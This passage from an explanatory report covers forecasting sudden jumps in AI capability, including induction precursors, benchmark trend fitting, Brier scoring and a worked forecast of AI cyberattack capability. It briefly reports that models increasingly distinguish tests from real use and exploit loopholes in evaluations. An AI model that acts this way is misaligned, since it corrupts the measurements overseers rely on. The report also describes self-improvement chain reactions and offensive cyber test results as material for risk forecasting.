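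### Forecasting a small ability from its precursor

Howe then tried to forecast induction, a basic ability to continue repeated text. If "Maria Lopez" appeared earlier in a passage and "Maria" comes up again, a model with this ability predicts "Lopez". Induction uses two parts of the network, one that links each token to the token before it and another that uses those links to find what followed the current token last time. The first part is a precursor, because it forms before the ability appears.

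Howe trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. When the precursor formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the networks acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977). It typically gave 975 steps of warning, about 15% of the training before induction appeared. A rule based on the network's overall error predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the ability was already appearing.

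Howe calibrated the forecasts on half of the networks, and intervals 300 steps wide contained the true time for all 15 of the others. That is a real improvement on the 1,750-step spread between networks, though someone who knew only the spread could already have made a fair guess. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It succeeded in ten out of ten cases with a wider network and nine out of ten with a different artificial language.

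A forecaster also needs to know how often the precursor gives a false alarm. Howe tested this by training networks that could never acquire induction, either because their data had no repetition or because they had too few layers. The precursor gave no false alarms in these networks. Howe then designed a language in which the precursor was useful for another reason, and it gave false alarms in all ten networks that could not learn induction. These false alarms disappeared when Howe required an early sign of the behaviour as well as the precursor.

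The fixed warning of 975 steps also failed when training became slower. Across 80 networks, the signal instead came after about 84% of the time needed for the ability to appear. Howe therefore predicted when the ability would appear by multiplying the time of the signal by 1.19, with a range from 1.11 to 1.36. This rule passed a further test on five new networks. If it also applied to a long training run and the signal came on day 60, the ability would be expected around day 71, probably between days 67 and 82.

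There is no reason yet to expect the rule to apply to a dangerous capability. The experiments covered only induction, mostly in networks with two layers, and researchers do not know the precursors of most dangerous capabilities. A leading developer also trains only one copy of its largest model, so it cannot calibrate the rule on 30 others. The method is still worth developing, because public checkpoints from three families of larger models also show the precursor appearing before induction.

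### Whether emergent abilities come from the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that these abilities may only appear to emerge suddenly because of how the models are scored. They argued that an all-or-nothing score stays near zero until a model is almost perfect, while a score that gives partial credit would show steady, predictable progress.

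The 30-step task shows how both descriptions can fit the same model. Its score rises from 90% to 98.75% when researchers score each step, and from 4% to 69% when they score the whole task. The harm from a dangerous capability often depends on completing the whole task, so the sudden rise matters even if the learning behind it was smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument still helps forecasters, because the per-step score can provide a warning while the whole-task score is near zero.

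Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that other studies found sudden improvements even with continuous scores, which give partial credit. Catherine Olsson and colleagues saw one in 2022 when they followed the training of 34 models. Every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text at the same time as it acquired induction.

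Howe's experiments suggest that a gradual score can also fail to give useful warning. Performance at induction rose slightly before the sudden improvement, but this early rise had almost no correlation (−0.03) with when the improvement came. The internal precursor predicted the timing far better.

According to Kendiukhov, part of the disagreement comes from plotting abilities against model size. How well a model predicts its training text is a better guide, and performance on a difficult task may stay at chance until this measure reaches a certain level. A forecaster can plot results against this measure and score the same attempts with and without partial credit. If the sudden rise disappears with partial credit, the forecaster can extrapolate the smoother score and use it to calculate success on the whole task. If the rise remains, the model has probably acquired a procedure or a critical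 missing skill, and the earlier trend is a poor guide to when the next rise will come.

### What remains hard to predict

Even when the smooth score is reliable, the calculation shows how many times misses must halve, but not how long that will take. On the 30-step task, the rise from 4% to 69% would take three years if misses halved once a year, but six months if they halved every two months. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the pace of progress to 2030 is hard to predict. It could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue as before, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

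Progress is also uneven across skills, so a model's general trend may be a poor guide to the one step that limits a particular task. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the measured miss rate may be wrong, and on a long task even a small error in that rate greatly changes the forecast. A forecaster who measures 5% misses per step when the true figure is 2.5% will expect the model to complete the 30-step task 21% of the time, but it can already do so 47% of the time.

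## Setting the odds of a jump

A forecaster who knows how quickly a model's errors are declining can calculate when it will complete a long task. But that pace can change, and people have often tried to predict it from a theory of how human experts think. These predictions usually failed, even when the theory was partly right.

### From human skill to machine progress

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic by using rules of thumb to narrow its search, and they believed that people solve problems in much the same way. If so, computers needed only more speed and better rules. Chess players do search selectively, but the theory didn't include an estimate of how much a champion has to know. About 15 years later, Simon estimated that masters recognise tens of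 thousands of patterns, and nobody knew how to give a program that many.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus erred in the other direction. In 1965 he argued that strong players sense which part of the board matters without working through the alternatives, and that machines following explicit rules lacked this intuition. De Groot's experiments support much of this description of human players. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match without human intuition. It had a library of openings and an elaborate formula for judging positions, but it won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus's objection held for longer in Go, where programs reached professional strength only after neural networks had learned to recognise promising moves.

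The cruder method of extending a trend worked better. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied it to chess programs' playing strength and predicted that a program would beat the best human players by 2000.

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum focused on knowledge instead of search, arguing that a program needs a great deal of everyday knowledge before it can learn well, because people understand new things by relating them to what they already know. Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, employed people to enter facts and rules by hand. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected that in the 1990s the system would know enough to learn mostly by reading, and that its progress would then speed up. By 2017 Cyc had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work and contained over 24 million rules and facts, but the expected speedup had not come. Language models later learned from text with almost no hand-entered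 knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that broad knowledge matters, but they had no evidence of how much a program would need, or that storing it their way would let the program learn by reading.

### Content or method

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly AI would advance. The main question was whether one project could overtake the rest of the world within days or weeks.

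Hanson thought such a jump very unlikely. He believed that ability consists mostly of accumulated content, meaning a vast number of facts, skills and tools, and that most economic progress comes from many small improvements in many places. Competitors also copy or buy each other's advances, so a leader seldom gets far ahead. Hanson accepted that AI could eventually make the whole economy grow much faster, but expected many organisations to share in that growth. He admired Cyc for taking content seriously, but Lenat and Feigenbaum expected content to make learning accelerate, while he drew the opposite conclusion about speed.

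Yudkowsky thought a few insights into method could matter more than any amount of content, because a system that learns well can acquire content for itself. He pointed out that human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar design, but human abilities are vastly greater. Hanson replied that much of this difference comes from people's ability to share what they learn, which lets content build up over generations.

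Yudkowsky also argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size, the total depends on whether *k* is below or above 1. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement produces an average total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting itself, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, growth continues until something else limits it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the value of *k* for AI research, which nobody could measure in 2008.

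Yudkowsky later had AlphaGo Zero as an example of a simple general method surpassing centuries of human Go knowledge within days. Hanson answered that a board game needs far less content than the wider world. Language models then provided evidence for both views. The models need enormous amounts of text, as Hanson's view suggests, but one general method extracts the content, whereas people had to enter it into Cyc.

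The spread of reasoning models is also mixed evidence about the odds of a jump. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its general index of AI capability rose by 6 points a year before these models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. A change of method can therefore more than double the pace. But rivals copied the new method quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found that in 2025 the ten best models, from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or less than five months of progress.

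So far, the evidence favours Hanson on how closely competitors follow each other and Yudkowsky on the power of general learning methods. It is still unclear whether AI systems that do AI research will push *k* above 1. Until that is known, a forecaster should expect progress to continue along the trend most of the time, but assign a substantial probability to a change of method.

### How recent forecasts turned out

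Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at Berkeley had released the MATH test, ran a contest in 2021 in which he paid professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. They were also slightly too pessimistic about video recognition, and too optimistic about recognising images altered to fool the model.

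The MATH result came from a single Google model, Minerva, which appeared on the last day that counted for the forecast. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the same forecast would have been too high. The accuracy of a forecast of a jump by a fixed date can depend heavily on when one company publishes.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasons in advance, including a list of likely sources of improvement. These forecasts were much better. He had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be at or below the actual result, and a 66% chance for MMLU. Two good forecasts are little evidence of lasting skill, but the published reasons let him check why he had been right. He found, for example, that he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data.

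Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

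| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
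| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, although it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

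One faster trend probably caused many of these errors, so they are not independent. They also do not show that every forecast should be more aggressive. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on a test of machine-learning research, too low on two other benchmarks and too high on one. The respondents expected unusually rapid progress, which may explain why they did better than the forecasters Todd reviewed. Even so, they expected leading developers' combined annualised revenue to reach only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on total employment or economic output.

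### Measuring distance from a trend

A forecaster can reduce the error Todd describes by using a scale on which progress is steadier than it is on raw scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

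where *α* is larger when a benchmark's questions are more alike in difficulty. A model with a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α*(*C* − *D*) rises from 0 to 2, the score rises to 88%, but another rise of 2 adds only ten percentage points. The researchers found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had taken several of the same tests, the method can also compare models that had none in common.

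The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected *α*(*C* − *D*) for MATH to rise by 0.67, and it rose by 2.61. That gain was about four times what they expected, compared with more than seven times in raw percentage points. The curve therefore explains part of their error, but they also expected much too little progress.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by about 1.2 points a month. The table compares the line with the scores of some of those models and two later ones.

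| Model | Released | Score | Trend | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | About 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | About 5 |

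The 13 models typically fell within about a month of the line, so a lead of five months looks like a jump. But the upper end of Epoch's 90% prediction interval, which also allows for uncertainty in the scores and the line, was almost exactly 174 when Fable 5.2 came out. Even if the trend had not changed, about one new record in 20 would have been above the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the score notable but caution that it is only one data point. Astra's earlier lead makes a faster trend more plausible, although Epoch changed its scoring method in November, which moved scores by about a point on average.

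A line fitted to all the results can hide earlier jumps. o1 was only 1.4 months ahead of the line for reasoning models. But it was more than eight points above the earlier trend, which is about 16 months of progress at the old pace and well outside the interval. A forecaster in December 2024 would have had only the earlier trend to use. To find out how often models have jumped, a forecaster should therefore compare each model with a line fitted only to the results that came before it.

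A jump also has to be distinguished from a lasting acceleration. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers tested a way to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, using simulated data. With a moderate amount of noise it usually took two to three months, but when the pace had not changed it still gave false alarms 38% of the time on average. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, and the test would detect a true acceleration 90% of the time. After a positive result, the chance rises to only 21%:

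(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.21.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Some forecasts are hard or impossible to score. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category during the year, so the question had no answer. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Its author at first thought the prediction had proved wrong, then decided the case was more ambiguous.

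Even a numerical score can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on Epoch's index, while Bogaart and colleagues later gave it 169. This revision increases Astra's lead, measured on the fitted trend, from less than one month to about three. In the index's formula, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch has to treat perfect scores as slightly lower. The index depends on how much lower, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A forecasting question should therefore name the version of the measure, who decides the result, and a substitute in case the measure disappears.

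A jump in general capability is only indirect evidence about a particular dangerous capability, such as cyberattack, so a forecaster also needs a separate measure of that capability. Lee reports that Astra led in mathematics, with 170, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

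### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a model's score will jump on a test of 30-step tasks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Write the question.** Will any model released between 1 January and 30 June 2027 miss at most half as many steps as the trend predicts for its release date? The test's publisher will decide, using version 2 of the test and the first score it publishes for each model.
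2. **Fit the trend, with an interval.** Results up to the end of 2026 show misses halving every six months. On the trend, the best model misses 5% of steps on 1 January and 2.5% on 30 June, which gives 47% end-to-end success by the later date. Record-setting models usually fall within four months of the trend, so the interval for 30 June runs from 1.6% to 4.0% of steps, or from 62% to 30% success. Missing half as many steps as predicted means being six months ahead. On 30 June that would be 1.25% of steps, and 69% success.
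3. **Count past departures.** The forecaster looks at the last ten half-years, using only the results available at the start of each to fit its trend. In two of them, at least one model was six months or more ahead. Adding one imaginary half-year with a jump and one without, so that a short record never gives a probability of 0% or 100%, produces (2 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 25%.
4. **Adjust for test results.** A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. The latest model fails mostly at one kind of step, but can do it if it gets 100 attempts and an automatic check. The forecaster judges this result three times as likely before a jump as at other times, which raises the odds to 3 to 3. The model also does much worse on unfamiliar cases, even with long reasoning. The forecaster judges this two thirds as likely before a jump, so the odds fall to 2 to 3.
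5. **State a probability.** Odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40%. The forecaster publishes this figure, the date and the reasons before any of the results are known.
6. **Score the forecast.** After 30 June, the forecaster compares the probability with what happened, and keeps the score even if the forecast was poor.

Counting past departures matters because new methods can produce much larger leads than ordinary scatter does. If the usual range of four months is two standard deviations, a bell curve gives any one model only about one chance in 700 of being six months ahead. In the example, such a lead occurred in two of ten half-years. Counting half-years instead of models also avoids counting one new method as several jumps when rival companies copy it.

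The adjustment is the least certain step, because few fields have had enough jumps to show how often a given test result came before one. If the forecaster had judged the first result only twice as likely before a jump as otherwise, the final probability would have been 31%, and this alternative is worth publishing too. Two results that reflect the same underlying weakness should count only once. Where no test results exist, the forecaster can use the checklist for learning from cases to help decide whether to raise or lower the figure, but it justifies only a small change.

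### Scoring the forecast

The Brier rule gives a forecast of probability *p* a score of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, which scores 0.86.

The 2025 survey had three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings that could be settled, and OpenAI raised the rating in all three areas.

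| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating? | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Most of the loss came from the question about biological weapons, where experts have also underestimated AI. But three questions are far too few to judge the group's skill.

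The Brier rule rewards honesty. If an event has a true probability *q*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second part does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes a jump has a 40% chance but says 20%, perhaps to avoid seeming alarmist, can therefore expect a worse score.

Scores can also show whether the test results improved the forecast. In the worked example, the forecaster can compare the final figure's score with that of the 25% estimate based only on past departures.

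| | 25%, from past departures | 40%, after test results |
|---|---|---|
| Score if a jump happens | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Score if it does not | 0.06 | 0.16 |

A single outcome is weak evidence of which figure was better. If jumps happen 40% of the time, the adjusted forecasts will score better by only about 0.02 on average. The forecaster would need about 170 independent questions to detect that difference reliably, which would take 85 years at two questions a year. A forecaster should therefore also predict many smaller results that can be settled within weeks, such as a new model's success on each kind of step.

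AI systems could help make and check this many forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. In a contest described by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. Alexander notes that researchers still need to find out how well these systems handle less ordinary questions, such as how likely one event would be if another happened. A forecaster can use the systems' answers as a cheap second opinion, but should score them separately on questions about jumps before giving them much weight.

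## A worked forecast for cyberattack capability

Cyberattack capability is a good subject for a worked forecast because it has many public test results and a recent apparent jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A forecaster can ask how large the jump was and whether anyone could have predicted it, then use the answers to forecast capability in 2027.

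### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

An attack on software takes two skills. Discovery is finding a weakness in the code, and exploit development is building something that uses that weakness.

Finding weaknesses probably depends more on recognition. In its June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new classes of weakness. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic had publicised. These reports suggest that much of the skill is familiarity with known types of weakness, although a weakness is easier to recognise after someone else has found it.

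Exploit development involves more construction, because many steps have to work together. Wiblin reports in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 built two fully working exploits for one version of Firefox, while Mythos Preview built 181. As on the 30-step task, a much smaller improvement in each step could produce a difference of this size. Over 50 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 98.5% makes success about 90 times as likely.

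The skills also reinforce each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected weakness is real, so a model that builds exploits well raises fewer false alarms. Nobody has measured how much of either skill is recognition, so this division is an inference.

### Seven months ahead of trend

To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, and only one focuses on defence. Epoch also corrected for impossible questions. One benchmark has 898 real weaknesses, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% could lead to a full exploit, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

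Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight line that had fitted the best models since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both intervals are above zero, so both models were probably ahead of the trend. Seven months is a jump only if models usually fall closer to the line than that, and a line that starts in early 2025 gives little history for estimating the usual distance. Much of the lead came from four benchmarks, which all test exploits or long attacks.

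Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch attributes the matching scores to comparisons that used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to benchmarks so nearly solved that they could not separate the two models. Harder benchmarks later did. Wiblin replies that safeguards may have worked, that many breaches stay hidden and that criminals may be slow to adopt new tools. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do. But Wiblin also thought it as likely as not that people had overstated Mythos Preview's abilities, and withdrew an earlier description of it as able to "break into almost any computer on Earth".

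### Whether discovery improved

The gain in discovery is less clear, because organisations began spending much more on the search at the same time. Epoch AI found that reports of serious weaknesses across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. The May count was 3.6 times the 2025 level, and the organisations could have reached it with an older model by searching 3.6 times as much, if each dollar had found as many weaknesses as before.

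The causes are a little easier to separate in Firefox's records. According to Wiblin, Mozilla fixed about 25 security weaknesses a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it used Opus 4.6 with new software for running the search. In April it fixed 423. Wiblin estimates that Mythos Preview accounted for more than 200 of these, and concludes that the model and the software both made a large difference. These figures don't show how much searching Mozilla did each month.

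The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This could mean that the model was no better at finding weaknesses, or that curl had few left to find.

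Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was very good at finding security weaknesses but that earlier models were too, and that its clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses are serious. These advantages could matter a great deal in practice. If a person needs two hours to check each report, finding a real weakness takes ten hours when one report in five is real, but two and a half hours when four in five are. To compare how well an old and a new model find weaknesses, researchers would have to give both the same code and the same budget.

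### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 of the steps on average. It also solved 73% of expert-level challenges that test one skill at a time.

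These results provide a test of the constant-failure model used for the 30-step task. If the chance of getting each step right is *p*, then completing three runs in ten implies that *p*³² = 0.3, so *p* is about 96.3%. The chance of completing at least *k* steps is *p*^*k*, so the average number of steps before the first failure is

*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² = *p*(1 − *p*³²) / (1 − *p*),

or about 18. Mythos Preview did better than this because its unfinished runs got further than expected. The seven of them averaged nearly 18 steps, whereas the model predicts about 12.

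The calculation also works in reverse, so *p* can be estimated from the average number of steps. The table shows how often each model should complete the range, given that estimate.

| | Average steps | Predicted full runs | Actual full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models got further than their rate of full completion would suggest. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, which would produce a result as low as Opus 4.6's about 9% of the time and one as low as Mythos Preview's about 25% of the time. If the gap is real, failures were concentrated late in the attack. One late step may have been much harder than the rest, or the models may have become less reliable as the task went on, as Zhao found in experiments with long series. Some runs may also have reached the 100-million-token limit before the model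 made a fatal mistake, since AISI found that scores were still rising at that limit. A record of where each run stopped would help separate these explanations.

The explanation matters for a forecast because the success rate could rise suddenly if a model learned one late step that had been blocking most runs.

AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. Completing the first range in 6 of 10 runs implies 98.4% accuracy per step, a miss rate less than half that of the first version. But if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time.

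### What a forecaster could have known in early 2026

A forecaster could probably have predicted that a model would soon complete The Last Ones. Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, averaged 16 steps, which implies a miss rate of 4.7% per step. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. If the miss rate halves each time task length doubles, the best model in April should have missed 3.5% to 3.9% of steps and completed The Last Ones in 28% to 32% of runs.

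The actual figure was 30%, but the close agreement is partly luck, because the same method predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete 22% of runs and the model completed none. The forecast is also a reconstruction made after the event. It does show that the average number of steps was a useful warning sign before any model had completed the range.

The seven-month lead on Epoch's index was much harder to foresee. Epoch's trend covered only two full half-years before 2026. If neither contained a lead that large, adding the two imaginary half-years from the earlier procedure gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%. Two of the four half-years are imaginary, so the figure is little more than a starting point.

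Several signs could have justified a higher forecast. One was AISI's faster trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* also reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI warned that tests with standard token budgets might underestimate newer models. Earlier models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes, but newer ones kept improving. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also predicted that the most significant AI development in cyber would very likely come from finding and exploiting weaknesses.

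With hindsight, these signs might have justified a probability of 35% or 40% for a lead of at least six months in the first half of 2026. They gave no good reason to predict April or Anthropic specifically. AISI's own tests also became too easy to measure the change, because Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six tasks that take people eight hours or more, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task.

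### An attack that experts had missed

There is evidence that models can go beyond known types of weakness. In July, Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic, the attack effectively halves its key strength.

Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If a scheme takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break, halving the exponent reduces the work to 2⁶⁴ operations, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

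Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so the model could not have just recalled it. The attack is therefore better evidence of construction than the Firefox weaknesses, which belonged to known classes. It may still combine familiar mathematical steps, and the researcher may have guided the model towards it. A single success also does not show how often similar searches fail. A mathematical attack is also unlike an attack on a company's network, where a model has to explore systems it cannot fully see. The HAWK result should make a forecaster more willing to expect new kinds of attack, but it is little evidence of how soon they will be common.

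The results for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, come closer to a familiarity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for known weaknesses. OpenAI was worried that the training data might have included these weaknesses, so it built a new set from 20 serious ones disclosed between June and August. The model scored 39% on the new set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

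Familiarity may explain some of this drop, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty. According to Epoch, ExploitBench includes only weaknesses that people know or strongly suspect can lead to a full exploit. If OpenAI did not choose the new ones in the same way, some may be impossible to fully exploit. Astra's progress was not just better recall of published exploits, because it also did much better on the new set than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did so with far fewer tokens and used two previously unknown weaknesses.

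### Late-2026 tests

Astra showed large gains on long attacks and on real software in independent tests, but almost none in avoiding detection. The security company Irregular ran the tests with OpenAI, and the results below come from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
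| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The contrast between short and long tasks is what one would expect if long attacks fail because of occasional misses. Sol already succeeded at most short tasks, so its score on them could rise only a little, but eliminating the remaining misses could more than double its success on long scenarios. Irregular graded the real systems by predicted difficulty, yet Sol did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, so people's expectations of difficulty are evidently a poor guide to how well a model will do.

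Whether Astra was a jump depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Mythos Preview scored 29% on the same long scenarios in April, five months before Astra scored 59%. If each scenario is a chain of equally difficult steps, the failure rate per step fell by a factor of 2.3, halving about every four months, which is only slightly faster than AISI's February trend. Astra's gain over Sol was about as large and took two months, but Sol was slightly behind Mythos Preview. A forecaster who compares each model only with its developer's previous one may mistake a developer's catching up for a jump.

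Results changed more abruptly on AISI's newest range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. Sol never solved it. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that its chief executive said they had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

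A steady fall in misses is unlikely to explain this change. Suppose Sol's true success rate was 5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 76%, about the lowest rate that could plausibly produce 11 successes in 11 runs. Under the constant-failure model, misses would have to fall by a factor of eleven. If they halve every four months, this should take about 14 months, but the models came out only two months apart. Astra more likely gained some ability that Sol lacked. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

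The evidence has important limits. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so another company's model might have solved the range before Astra appeared. The network was small, with no cloud services, and nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. A mistake in its setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what ordinary users could do with these models.

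Test results on heavily protected software also conflict. OpenAI reports that Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system in expert-led assessments. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The experts may have given more help, or the two organizations may have defined "hardened" differently. A forecasting question about hardened systems should therefore specify the test and how much help the model is allowed.

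### Real attacks

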